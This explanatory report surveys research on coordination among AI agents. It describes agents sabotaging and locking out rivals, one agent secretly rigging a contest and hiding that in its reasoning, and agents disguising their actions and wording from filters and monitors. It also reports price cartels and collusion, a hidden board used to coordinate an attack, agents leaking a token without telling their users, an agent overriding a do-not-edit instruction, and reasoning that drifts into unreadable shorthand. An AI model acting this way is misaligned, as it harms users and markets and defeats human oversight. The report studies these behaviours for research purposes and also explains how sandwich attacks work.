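The budget and the merge queue each required a decision about what to leave out, which a leader could make once for everybody. In the merge queue, Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's priorities did about as well without a leader, as did Sonnet 5 agents that were also told to drop the last change, though the version with a leader had only five runs per scenario. The best teams reached 97% of the optimum. When agents build a game together, a leader has no similar list of items to cut from. Telling one agent to build the combat system doesn't settle how its code should work with an inventory that another agent is still changing.

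The leaders also had different jobs. The budget leader had instructions to maximise the value of the finished work, and sometimes had sole control of the tools. The chief executive handed out assignments, but Anthropic doesn't say that it controlled what went into the repository. Cursor's planners kept exploring the code and creating new tasks as the project changed, which went beyond assigning roles.

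Team size may also matter. Even in the budget setting, teams of 16 with a leader didn't beat the coordinator, and some swarms had five times as many agents. Anthropic's test may also not have been sensitive enough to detect a benefit, because all the games were bad and the company didn't publish separate figures for each type of prompt.

### When silence works as well

The clinic setting shows that letting agents message each other can be useless or even harmful. The calendar was full, so helping an urgent patient meant moving a routine appointment and rebooking that patient. Each team had 17 to 52 agents, one per caller, who shared patient notes and the calendar. In some teams, the agents could also message each other. For four of the five models, silent teams did at least as well as teams that could talk. With Opus 5, silent teams succeeded in 81% of cases and talking teams in 70%.

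Teams often failed to book patients even when an agent had the necessary information. Of the patients that Opus 5's teams failed to book when facts came in over several calls, 80% had at least one agent with all the urgency facts by the end. For 57%, the agent handling the patient had those facts when it last acted. Many of these agents booked a later day instead of displacing a routine appointment. Sonnet 5's agents often offered a waiting-list place or self-care advice, though they also lacked information more often.

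Moving another patient's appointment was the right choice in these scenarios, though an agent could reasonably hesitate to do it. When the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call, the teams' success rate rose from 71% to 95% with Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% with Sonnet 5. Both final rates are higher than the coordinator's, but the coordinator apparently worked without these instructions.

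Conversation also takes time. In one experiment in *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026), agents gathered resources and made tools in a simulated world where some resources required several agents at once. Planning and talking counted towards a time limit.

| Three GPT-5.4 agents | Average score | Steps completed | Failures from missing tools or materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting independently | 809 | 100 | 0.24 |
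| Directed by a leader | 267 | 68 | 0.11 |
| Discussing plans in turn | 182 | 54 | 0.07 |

The last column suggests that discussion made plans more workable. But the agents carried out fewer of them, and the lost steps were probably the most valuable, since the best resources require tools that take time to make. The figures are averages over only five runs, and scores varied widely between runs. A leader did raise the average score of six agents running on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini from 87 to 142.

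Yang and colleagues also tried letting agents talk only when their plans didn't fit together. Every agent commits to a plan before acting. A program groups the plans by goal and estimates whether enough agents with the right tools will arrive in time. If not, it opens a conversation among the agents concerned and shows them what is likely to fail. Yang and colleagues report that this improved results but required more messages and decisions. The method needs a program that encodes what each task requires, which is easier to write for a game than for an unfamiliar codebase.

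Requiring agents to make announcements does not guarantee that they coordinate. Silva and Macharet (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Solve Collaborative Tasks?*, required agents in a simulated rescue to broadcast a message after every action. Half of the models, all fairly small and now dated, still failed to save both victims in a case with two agents.

### Coordinating without knowing about each other

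Agents can coordinate without messages if they leave useful information where others will find it. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave each of four agents a short arithmetic problem and a place to save intermediate results. The instructions described this place as part of the agent's own workspace and didn't mention other agents, but all four shared it.

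Two of the agents each had half of a problem. In one run, one agent had to add the digits of 659838, which gives 39, and the other had to add the digits of 861298, which gives 34. Both had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, but neither had the other's number.

With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both agents gave the right answer in 48 of 50 runs. They saved their own results, checked the store again and found the missing half. In a later set of runs, they succeeded 49 times out of 50 with a shared store and never with private ones. A second researcher, who rebuilt the experiment from a written description, got 47 successes with a shared store and none with private ones.

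This depended on an ordinary instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting". Without it, the number of runs in which an agent read another's entry fell from 50 to 1 in both versions of the experiment. Every agent given half a problem looked at the store at the start, when it was empty. Without the instruction, none listed its contents again after the other agent had saved a result, and many never saved their own results.

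Other models failed because their agents rarely wrote anything down. Claude Sonnet 5's agents saved their half of the problem in 9 of 50 runs, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's in none of 100. When the researchers put the missing value in the store beforehand, both models used it almost every time.

The agents probably weren't trying to communicate. GPT-6 Astra saved its results equally often whether the store was shared or private, which is what we would expect if it were making notes for itself. Of 381 agents that read another agent's entry while working on half a problem, only 21 mentioned another party in their recorded reasoning.

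The task was also unusually easy to coordinate on, because the instructions named the missing value, so each agent knew what to look for. When the second researcher used different wording, GPT-6 Astra's successes fell to 13 in 50, though some technical settings also differed. All the agents in a run were copies of one model, which would make them more likely to label and look for results in the same way.

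### Not sent, not read or not kept

The shared ordering and booking tasks in *Worse Together* make it possible to separate these failures. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 users ordered food under a spending cap or booked a trip whose cost they had to divide. One user made a particular request, such as having only a side dish or eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the talking teams did.

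Requests rarely went unhonoured because nobody sent them. In 94–99% of the teams' completed orders and bookings, the request was sent to the agent that placed the order. But that agent had the request in its context, the text a model has before it when it chooses an action, in only 47–67% of cases when it placed the order. In most of the other cases, the agent acted before the message reached it. Agents honoured the request 56–68% of the time when it was in their context and 19–36% of the time when it wasn't.

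As a rough estimate from the middle of each range, teams would honour the request about 47% of the time, and about 62% if it always arrived before the order. Reading it in time would therefore help, but not enough to close the gap with the coordinator, which succeeds twice as often.

In an experiment that supports this, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders and bookings with several changes. Retrying without changes worked surprisingly often, so the other results need to be compared with that success rate.

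| Change | Opus 5, request honoured | Sonnet 5, request honoured |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 30% |
| Only a leader may place the order | 47% | 29% |
| Nobody may place the order with messages unread | 73% | 62% |
| The same, plus notes on each item and owners' confirmation | 79% | 72% |

The leader didn't help, probably because it could place the order too early, like any other agent. Requiring agents to read their messages did help, much as telling them to check the workspace helped in the shared-store experiment. A platform can enforce the message-reading requirement without knowing anyone's goals.

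Some failures happen even after an agent has read the message. In 65–77% of the team runs, at least one agent made a change that went against the request, such as removing an item the user had asked for. In more than half of the runs with Anthropic's models, an agent also made a claim about a person that its information didn't support, according to a Claude judge. The researchers don't show that either behaviour caused the lower success rate. The clinic agents that had the facts but didn't book the patient failed at a similar point, as did the coding agents that broke their promises in *CooperBench*.

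Withholding information matters more when agents don't realise that others need it. Anthropic divided facts among groups of four agents so that the facts they shared favoured the wrong choice and the facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, but groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on other models 17–36%. Some of the groups' errors may again come from failing to act on what others said, since a group can hear a decisive fact and still keep its first opinion.

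In most of these experiments, sending the plan was the easiest step. The failures came mainly from agents that acted before reading the plan, or read it and did something else. A platform can make agents wait for their messages. It needs a record of what they agreed to, and a way to reject actions that break the agreement, to stop them from ignoring those messages.

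## When published plans cause harm

So far, plans have mostly failed because agents ignored them or couldn't rely on them. But plans can also do harm when others read and believe them. A rival can trade against an announced order, and sellers can watch one another's prices to avoid competing. Agents can also rely too heavily on a public statement, or announce a plan just to make others give way.

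### Trading ahead of a pending order

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain. They add transactions in batches called blocks, every twelve seconds on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. Before a trader's order is added, it may wait in a queue that anyone can read. The order is a plan that others can easily exploit, because it specifies the asset and the amount, and the trader's signature makes it credible.

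Many trades on Ethereum go through an automated market maker, a program that holds two assets and raises the price of one each time somebody buys it. In a sandwich attack, a bot sees a pending purchase, buys first, waits for the victim's purchase to raise the price further, and then sells. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering* (Mizrach and Yoshida, 2025) gives an example from 10 May 2025, in which the victim wanted to spend 0.83 ETH (Ethereum's currency, then worth about $2,370 a unit) on a token called RATO.

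| Order in the block | Pays | Receives | ETH per million RATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot buys | 1.5869 ETH | 319.5 million RATO | 0.00497 |
| Victim buys | 0.8300 ETH | 157.4 million RATO | 0.00527 |
| Bot sells | 319.5 million RATO | 1.6416 ETH | 0.00514 |

Without the bot, the victim would have received 167.1 million RATO, or about 6% more. The bot gained 0.0547 ETH, about $130, but kept only around $5. Most of the rest went to the block's builder, the firm that chooses which transactions go into a block and in what order.

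Bots pay builders so much because they compete for position. In *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) recorded bots outbidding one another on fees for an early place in a block. They estimated that bots had earned at least $6 million from one easily measured kind of trade, in which a bot buys and sells within a single transaction at a guaranteed profit. That figure excludes sandwich attacks, which are harder to identify.

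Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, counted 1.79 million sandwich attacks on public Ethereum orders in the three years to June 2026. The cost to traders is less certain. A public dashboard showed $4.7 million of bot profits over 30 days in early 2026. Three trades in nearly worthless tokens accounted for 99% of that total, according to *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a post on the forum of Flashbots, which runs a private channel for orders. In one of them, the dashboard recorded a loss of $1.79 million for a user who had spent $1.44. Correcting the three trades cut the average profit per attack from $76 to less than $1.

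### Hiding the order

Traders can avoid the public queue by sending orders privately to builders. Heimbach and colleagues found that the public queue's share of Ethereum token trades fell from 60% in mid-2023 to below 20% in mid-2026. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) reports that 37% of victims switched to private channels within 60 days of their first attack. But private transactions grew from 32% to 50% of all Ethereum transactions during the four months studied, so some victims would probably have switched anyway.

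Sending orders privately has not ended the attacks. Heimbach and colleagues found 30,607 attacks on private Ethereum orders by seven bots that probably belong to one operator. Some private channels show order details to selected bots, which bid for the right to trade just after the user and return part of the profit. One channel reveals only some details of each order, and another mixes real orders with decoys. A bot that reads both can match their records to work out which orders are real and fill in missing details. The researchers can't prove that the attackers did this, but 21% of the victims they could trace to a channel had used those two channels and no others.

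An agent with regular habits can reveal its plans without announcing them. On Base, a network built on top of Ethereum, three wallets sold similar amounts roughly every two minutes, more than 230 times in all. One bot traded in the blocks just before and after these sales, and it probably didn't need to see any orders beforehand. About half its attacks succeeded, and it made only about $200 before fees.

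A stronger protection is for the trader to commit to an order first and reveal it later. The trader publishes a fingerprint, a short code computed from the order and a secret random number. Once the fingerprint has a place in the queue, the trader reveals the order and the number, and anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. The extra step makes trading slower. A trader can also back out by refusing to reveal the order if the price has moved the wrong way, unless refusing would mean losing a large enough deposit.

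In an encrypted queue, the trader encrypts the whole order before submitting it. One common design divides the key among several holders, who together decrypt the orders after the network has fixed their sequence. Because the holders do the decrypting, the trader can't withhold the order. *SoK* (2026), a survey of these attacks and defences, warns that someone has to manage the keys, trading depends on decryption being available, and the network may slow down.

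The key holders could also sell an early look at the orders. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) shows that a leaked long-term key exposes every later batch of orders until the key changes, while a leak tied to one batch exposes only that batch.

Secrecy can also protect manipulators. *Reveal, Correct, Then Pay* (2026) examines perpetual futures, contracts with no end date whose holders make regular payments to one another based on prices. Encrypting pending orders stops bots from exploiting them, but it can also delay the traders who would correct a distorted price, so whether it helps depends on the market.

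Ethereum's own rules don't yet include an encrypted queue. Elowsson, Florentine and Ma proposed one called LUCID in *EIP-8184* in March 2026. *h is for hardness*, a note by Ethereum developers on priorities for a future upgrade, calls the design interesting but not yet mature enough.

### Sellers that watch one another's prices

Openness can also hurt buyers. Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight selling agents, each trying to maximise its own profit and all paying the same wholesale price of 10. Buyers choose the cheapest seller, so competition should push prices down towards 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on price floors by the third round. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board.

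A public board can support high prices by making it easy for sellers to catch and punish anyone who undercuts them. Suppose three sellers, each with a unit cost of 10, charge 15 and split 90 buyers equally, so each earns 150 a round. One of them could charge 14.99, take all the buyers and earn about 449 that round. But if its rivals see this and charge 10 from the next round on, it earns nothing more. Undercutting is then less profitable than keeping the price at 15 if the market lasts more than about three rounds. If the rivals took five rounds to notice, undercutting would be more profitable unless the market lasted more than about fifteen rounds.

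Anthropic doesn't report how many times it ran the game or what prices the agents charged. The missing prices matter because identical prices alone don't prove collusion. Sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price if they competed fiercely, but that price would be close to 10. The agreed price floors are much clearer evidence of collusion.

Other experiments support the idea that programs can keep prices high without exchanging messages. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs set prices against each other, and the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one undercut the other, both cut their prices for a while, then gradually raised them again. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that sellers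 running on language models also reached high prices, and that harmless-looking changes to the prompt affected how high the prices were.

There are good reasons to doubt that these results carry over directly to real markets. The simple programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, and a real market would change in that time. Language models remove much of that delay, but the experiments still involve a few similar sellers with stable costs and demand. In a real market, new sellers can enter and large buyers can bargain.

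Training can also change the behaviour. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude agents formed cartels in a simulated vending business after Anthropic trained them on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of a later model.

Evidence from petrol stations suggests that the danger isn't confined to simulations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German stations after pricing software became widely available. In local markets with two or three stations, profit margins rose only if all of them adopted it. They had to infer from pricing patterns which stations used the software, so the finding is not conclusive.

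A market operator can forbid private channels between sellers, but buyers need to see prices. It could show current prices to buyers and only delayed or averaged ones to sellers, though a seller's agent might pose as a buyer. Competition law is also better suited to explicit agreements than to sellers that independently match a public price.

Agents can also use a shared channel for purposes its operators did not want. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents used a hidden message board to coordinate their attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

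### Giving a public statement too much weight

A public statement can do harm even when it is honest and nobody tries to exploit it. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, consider agents that each want their estimate of something to be accurate but also close to the others' estimates. Traders are in this position if they care about both what an asset is worth and what others will pay for it.

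Each agent has its own private estimate and also sees a public one. If r is the share of its reward that depends on matching the others, the weight it gives the public estimate in equilibrium is

w = α / (α + (1 − r)β)

Here α is the precision of the public estimate and β is the precision of each private one. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so halving the typical error quadruples the precision. The weight rises with r because an agent learns from the public estimate about both the asset and what the others have read.

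Suppose the public estimate is typically off by $2 and each private one by $1. An agent that cares only about accuracy gives the public estimate a weight of 1/5, which reduces its typical error to $0.89. If r is 3/4, the weight rises to 1/2 and the typical error to $1.12, which is worse than the $1 error the agent would have had without the public estimate.

This makes the group worse off because, in the model, one agent's gain from matching is another's loss. If matching benefited the group as a whole, as it does when drivers choose the same side of the road, the public estimate could be worth the lost accuracy.

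Svensson (2006) replied that the model mostly supports openness. Making the public estimate more precise does harm only if r is above 1/2 and the public estimate is less than one eighth as precise as a private one. In the example it is a quarter as precise, so improving it would help. If it were as precise as the private estimates, the typical error would fall to $0.82. Svensson thought public institutions' information was unlikely to be so much worse than everyone else's.

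Publishing rough forecasts to agents that have good information of their own calls for care. Cornand and Heinemann (2008), in *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination*, argue for making public information as precise as possible but sometimes giving it to only some of the agents. In a later experiment, they found that people gave public information more weight than private information, but less than the theory predicts. The harm may therefore be smaller among people than in the model, but language-model agents would need to be tested separately.

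### When learning about a shortcut makes drivers slower

Accurate information can also leave the people who receive it worse off. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2018) call this the informational Braess paradox, after a mathematician who showed that adding a road to a network can slow everyone down.

Suppose 4,000 drivers can take either of two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. The drivers split evenly, so each spends 20 minutes on a narrow road and 45 on a wide one, for a total of 65.

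A new link then opens that takes no time to cross and lets drivers use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. Only some drivers know about it. Each of them gains by using it, whatever the others do, and the rest still split evenly between the old routes.

| Drivers told about the link | Their journey | Everyone else's journey |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65 minutes |
| 1,000 | 50 minutes | 70 minutes |
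| 3,000 | 70 minutes | 80 minutes |
| All 4,000 | 80 minutes | – |

When 3,000 drivers know, their journeys take five minutes longer than before anyone told them. None of them can save time by returning to an old route, which would now take 80 minutes.

Telling fewer drivers isn't a complete remedy. When only 1,000 know, they save 15 minutes each, but the other 3,000 lose five minutes each, so total travel time is unchanged. A toll or a limit on the link would deal with the congestion more directly.

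Acemoglu and colleagues show that the paradox can't occur if the network is a chain of sections in which every route through a section includes a road that no other route uses. It can occur in any other layout. A computing platform could have the same problem if it told most of its agents about a faster path that runs through two busy servers.

### Racing to commit first

An agent can also use a plan to force others to yield. In the game of Chicken, if one agent irrevocably commits to pressing ahead, its rival must either yield or clash with it, so each agent has an incentive to commit first.

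Commitments are dangerous when both agents make them before either hears from the other. With the earlier payoffs (6 each if both yield, 7 for the one that presses ahead and 2 for the other if only one does, and nothing if both do), agents that can't commit have an equilibrium in which they clash in 11% of rounds and earn an average of 4.67 each. Suppose each agent now gets one chance to commit beforehand, without seeing what the other does. If neither commits, they play as before.

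This first stage is another game of Chicken, since each agent wants to be the only one to commit. If nothing distinguishes the agents, each commits with probability 7/13, or about 54%. They then clash in 31% of rounds, and their average payoff falls to 3.23, which is less than they would each get if neither could commit.

Better reasoning may not prevent published plans from causing harm. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents may rush into commitments before they have thought them through. An agent that learns of a rival's commitment has a reason to give in, so it may prefer to commit early and avoid learning what the rival has done. But if the rival has done the same, neither will yield.

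This argument is mostly theoretical, but blockchains provide some evidence that racing wastes money. Ethereum sometimes discards a block after broadcasting it, which exposes the private orders inside. Heimbach and colleagues found that a typical successful attacker kept $37 after fees when those orders had never reached the public queue, but one cent when they had and many more bots could see them. This shows only the cost of a race, not how often rival commitments collide, because the bots were competing for a place in a block and could lose without a clash.

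An arbiter can prevent the worst outcome by accepting only one of two incompatible commitments, as the drone filing system does with flight plans. This still rewards the agent that files first. If the arbiter instead collects requests for a short period and draws lots between those that conflict, an agent gains nothing by filing a millisecond earlier.

### Who should see a plan

Publishing a plan makes sense when readers can do little with it except keep out of the way. This is largely true of satellite paths, although some operators consider theirs commercially sensitive. It is much less true of a large order to buy a token, because other traders can use the information to buy first.

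Sometimes only the affected parties need to see a plan. Drone operators, for example, share flight details only with operators whose planned flights are nearby. In a market, though, the parties affected by a seller's next price include its rivals, and showing them that price could help the sellers collude.

An arbiter can check each agent's plans against capacity without showing them to other agents, or give each agent private advice, as the mediator does in Chicken. Some blockchain networks come close to this by sending all orders to a single operator, which keeps the queue private. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) found no sustained or economically meaningful sandwich attacks on such networks. Heimbach and colleagues found none on Arbitrum, one of the largest, and relatively few on Base.

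But the arbiter then holds information worth stealing or selling. Solana, another blockchain, sends orders to a small set of validators, the computers that will produce its next blocks. Heimbach and colleagues counted 28 million attacks on Solana, which earned the attackers' bots about $345 million after fees. In the earliest period, half of the attacks were in blocks from validators that had more than their share of attacks. Organisations that support the network later withdrew backing from suspect validators, but attacks continued at about 20,000 a day. Many of the victims used the same few trading apps.

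An arbiter could publish plans after agents have carried them out, so that outsiders can check whether it favoured anyone or leaked information. Agents with regular habits would still be at risk, because their past plans would help others predict their future plans.

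## What hidden goals and reasoning cost

Keeping a plan private protects an agent from rivals, but other agents then have to guess what it is doing. Suppose agent B keeps stopping jobs that agent A runs on a server. If A doesn't know that B exists, it will look for a fault in the server. Even if A knows about B, it may not know what B is trying to do. If B promises to leave the jobs alone, A may be unable to tell whether B is lying, and B may stop the jobs the next day even if the promise was sincere.

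An agent may therefore lack four kinds of knowledge about another agent: that it exists, what its goal is, whether its statements are true, and how it will behave even when it is sincere. These gaps need different remedies. A could learn from a list of the server's users that B exists, but not what B's goal is, and a perfect lie detector wouldn't help A predict an agent that can't foresee its own behaviour. Hammond and colleagues point out that missing information can cause miscoordination between agents with the same goal as well as conflict between agents with competing ones, so opacity can cause problems even inside one company.

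### Three orders for one program

Anthropic tested agents that started out unaware of each other's existence and goals, basing the test on behaviour it had seen in real use. It gave three copies of one model, each on its own virtual machine, four hours to rewrite the same Python program, and told each to use a different programming language. The program ran on a fourth machine that all three could change. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model.

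Whichever model they ran on, agents whose work kept disappearing quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, though they could have suspected a technical fault or a colleague with different orders. They sabotaged one another's work and protected their own by stopping programs, shutting each other out and disguising what they had installed. The sabotage became more aggressive as the conflict went on.

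Anthropic sorted the runs by outcome. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The remaining runs never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

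In many of the truces, the agents left notes apologising for the sabotage, removed it, explained that their orders conflicted and asked a person to step in. This was sensible because the program could not end up in three languages at once.

The 98% figure reflects only how runs ended. Some Mythos runs counted as truces even though one agent had locked the others out before reversing the lockout. On a system that customers were using, the lockout could have caused damage before it was reversed. Anthropic notes that more capable models can also take forceful action faster.

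A truce may not serve the users either. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a contest in which the best-performing version would win. The agent assigned the Rust language looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and warned itself in its written reasoning not to be caught doing so. The agents assigned Go and TypeScript lost, conceded and abandoned their users' instructions. They had seen the proposal but not the reasoning behind it.

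### What the experiment doesn't separate

Anthropic didn't test a version in which the agents learned each other's goals at the start, so the results don't show how much of the sabotage came from not knowing those goals and how much from the conflicting orders themselves. Agents that recognised the others' behaviour as the result of conflicting orders stopped escalating, which suggests that knowing the goals helps. But those agents may also have been more restrained to begin with.

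A better test would compare agents told nothing about each other, agents told only that two others are working on the program, agents also told the others' target languages, and agents given a rule for deciding who goes ahead. If knowing the languages prevented most of the sabotage, ignorance was the main cause, but if only the rule prevented it, disclosing goals would help much less.

An accident at Anthropic suggests that agents can fight even when their goals don't conflict. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 describes agents that had to solve mathematics problems. A faulty set-up sometimes started several of them in the same workspace, where they shared files, tools and a limit on requests. Many of them shut down the others' processes and disguised their own to avoid being shut down. Some wrongly concluded that a safety filter was reading their reasoning and stopping them,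 so they began to disguise their wording too. No agent needed another to fail at mathematics. They fought because they were in each other's way and didn't know why their work kept stopping. Anthropic found only one such incident in its monitoring, so it is evidence that these fights can happen but not that they are common.

Not knowing about other agents does no harm when none of them interferes. The GPT-6 Astra agents that combined two halves of a problem through a shared store nearly always succeeded, even though their instructions didn't mention the other agents.

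Paliskara and colleagues found that a leader and clearly stated priorities helped agents share a computing budget, which is the closest evidence on stating goals openly. But agents can use a ranking of jobs to decide who should give way as well as to learn what everyone wants, so the result supports having a rule about who gives way at least as much as it supports disclosing goals.

Anderson worries that if training makes agents pursue their tasks more aggressively, smaller mistakes in setting them up could trigger such conflicts, even among agents that are supposed to cooperate.

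### Deciding whom to believe

Agents that communicate have to judge what they hear. Anthropic tested this with an agent that makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, that depend on conditions it can't observe. Four scripted scouts each report on some of these conditions, and their reports overlap. One scout lies at a fixed rate about facts that affect the decision. The agent gets no warning that a scout may be unreliable, but it can notice when one contradicts the others.

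Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules, one that trusts every report and one that ignores the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy at choosing routes stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the rule that ignores the liar.

This liar was easier to catch than a real opponent would be. A rival agent could limit its lies to things that nobody else can see, or tell the truth until a lie would benefit it most. Neither tactic would produce an early contradiction.

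In Anthropic's hidden-profile test, which divides facts among four agents, groups do badly if they make the opposite mistake and give too little weight to facts that only one agent knows. The groups made choices about matters such as hiring, investments and buying property, and succeeded if the right option won a majority, meaning at least three of the four votes. Agents voting at random would succeed in 31% of episodes. Groups using the weakest model succeeded in only 17%, so they did worse than if they had ignored the evidence and voted at random.

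An agent that doubted every unusual claim would resist the lying scout but would also dismiss a colleague who had the decisive fact. Suppose the shared facts make option A three times as likely to be right as option B, and another agent then reports a private fact that would prove B right. An honest agent would report this only if it were true, while a liar would report it either way. The listener should switch to B only if it thinks the chance that the speaker is a liar is below one in three. No single level of trust is right for every speaker. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model can get better at telling the cases apart, but an agent meeting a stranger has no past record to judge by.

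Agents may also act on information before checking it. Inc. Russia reports on an experiment in which Emergence AI ran eight simulated towns of ten agents each. On the tenth day, the researchers showed every agent a forged memo from the town's administrator, which claimed that people were preparing a law to shut down their world. The agents in all eight towns began to act without first checking it. Within 78 minutes, agents running on Gemini passed a law to preserve their heritage. Some agents running on DeepSeek investigated and published a correction in less than three hours, but the false story continued to circulate.

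Omissions may be easier to correct than lies. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes a test by the company AE Studio, in which coding agents could get help from a forum of other agents if they gave away a secret token. Of the 43 agents that gave it away, only eight told their users unprompted, but all 43 admitted it when asked. Asking directly might work less well on an agent that belongs to somebody else.

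Owners can also tell an agent to lie. Anthropic found that the newer Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow a developer's instructions to say things it knew were false. Other agents normally can't see those instructions, so they can't tell whether to believe an agent just by knowing which model it runs on.

### Whether written reasoning shows what drives a model

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If that text reliably showed why a model acted as it did, a platform could read it instead of relying on the agent's messages to others. The evidence from 2026 on whether it does is mixed, and most of what follows comes from a developer's tests of its own models.

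Researchers at Anthropic compared what Mythos 5 wrote with measurements of activity inside the model. In some cases it made up information while its internal activity indicated that it recognised this as wrong. In others it stopped a task early for reasons it did not mention, such as a limited token budget. It also sometimes considered how a grader would score its work but almost never wrote this down.

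Such measurements need interpretation and can be wrong. When the company tried to measure whether the model suspected it was being tested, its methods gave inconsistent results. The measurements are still a reason not to treat the written text as a complete account of the model's motives.

Reasoning can also become unreadable. When Mythos 5 worked on a card puzzle during training, most of the episodes with long reasoning began in ordinary language and gradually moved to a mixture of symbols and invented shorthand that people could not follow. The model typically returned to ordinary language before replying to a person or using a tool, so someone who read only its replies would not have noticed the problem.

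Anthropic is more positive about Opus 4.8, and says the model's written reasoning is a good reflection of its later behaviour. This is compatible with the findings on Mythos 5, because written reasoning can accurately predict an action while omitting a reason for it. An agent waiting for a server may need only the prediction, but the missing reason matters when circumstances change. For example, an agent that stopped because it was short of tokens will probably stop again the next time it runs short.

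Training against bad reasoning could make this worse. Anderson argues that if a behaviour still earns a high reward, adding a monitor to catch it gives models a reason to do it more subtly. He also warns that training agents to work together within a tight token budget could make their messages harder for people to interpret.

### Sincere agents that still surprise others

An agent's honest statement is of little use if the agent then does something else. The coding agents in *CooperBench* that broke explicit promises had no motive to deceive their partners, since they worked on the same software. Inc. Russia reports that agents in the simulated towns recognised an attack by malicious messages and warned the others, but some kept using the material. One tried to open the malicious link again about 46 hours after the attack ended.

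Anthropic found a similar case while monitoring Mythos 5. An agent and its supervising agent had both written that a person had told them not to edit a running job. The subordinate then cited an instruction from its supervisor as permission to edit the job. Anthropic found this kind of rationalisation in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. But at just under that rate, a million responses from a group of agents could still include nearly 100 such cases.

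The less predictable agents are, the more spare capacity a shared resource needs. Suppose 100 agents each honestly announce that they will use 10 units, and each agent's actual use has a standard deviation of 2 units. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, they mostly cancel out. Total demand then has a standard deviation of 20 units, and a reserve of about 47 units above the announced 1,000 limits overload to 1% of rounds. If the agents are copies that all misjudge by the same amount, the standard deviation is 200 units and the reserve has to be about 465. The agents are equally honest in both cases, and observing a single agent would not show whether its errors are shared.

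### What private information costs in a bargain

When agents can gain by misstating what something is worth to them, the resulting loss can be calculated exactly in one simple case. A seller owns an item worth c to it, and a buyer values the item at v. Each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each side knows only its own. A trade would benefit both whenever v is greater than c.

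Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) analysed a rule under which both sides submit a price at the same time. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's price, they trade halfway between the two. In one equilibrium, wherever a trade is possible,

buyer's offer = (2/3)v + 1/12

seller's price = (2/3)c + 1/4

The buyer's offer reaches the seller's asking price only if the buyer's value, v, exceeds the seller's value, c, by at least 1/4. Suppose an hour on a server is worth 0.4 to the agent that has it and 0.6 to another agent. Both would gain from a trade at 0.5, but the buyer offers 0.48 and the seller asks for 0.52, so they don't trade.

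If the buyer offered its full 0.6, it would trade more often but pay more each time, and its average gain would fall from 0.061 to 0.046. The seller has a similar reason to ask for more than its true value.

The total loss can be calculated from the gap d = v − c, which has probability density 1 − d between 0 and 1. The average possible gain is the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. The two sides miss the part of that integral from 0 to 1/4, which is 5/192, so they capture 27/32 of the possible gain, or 84%. About 44% of the worthwhile trades fail, but these are the least valuable ones.

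Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no other trading rule can do better on average in this case, provided that both sides take part voluntarily and no outsider contributes money. A different negotiating protocol therefore can't recover the remaining 16%, but reliable evidence of what the item is worth to each side could, because neither side could then misstate its value.

Agents could also do far worse than 84%. If the buyer always offers 0 and the seller always asks for 1, neither gains by changing its own price alone, and they never trade.

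### Why agents might fight when both would lose

Agents that fail to agree on a trade lose only the gain they would have made, but agents that can't agree on how to divide a contested resource may end up fighting over it. The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states go to war, when war is destructive and some settlement would leave both sides better off. One of his answers is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it. The other is that a side may be unable to commit to keeping a settlement.

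An example with two agents shows how private information can cause a fight. They contest 100 units of computing time, and each would lose 10 units by fighting. Agent A is equally likely to be strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 40% chance, and only A knows which. A strong A can expect a net 70 units from fighting and a weak A can expect 30, so each will accept an offer of that size.

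| B's offer to A | If A is weak, B gets | If A is strong, B gets | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 units | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 30 units | 70 | 10, after a fight | 40 |

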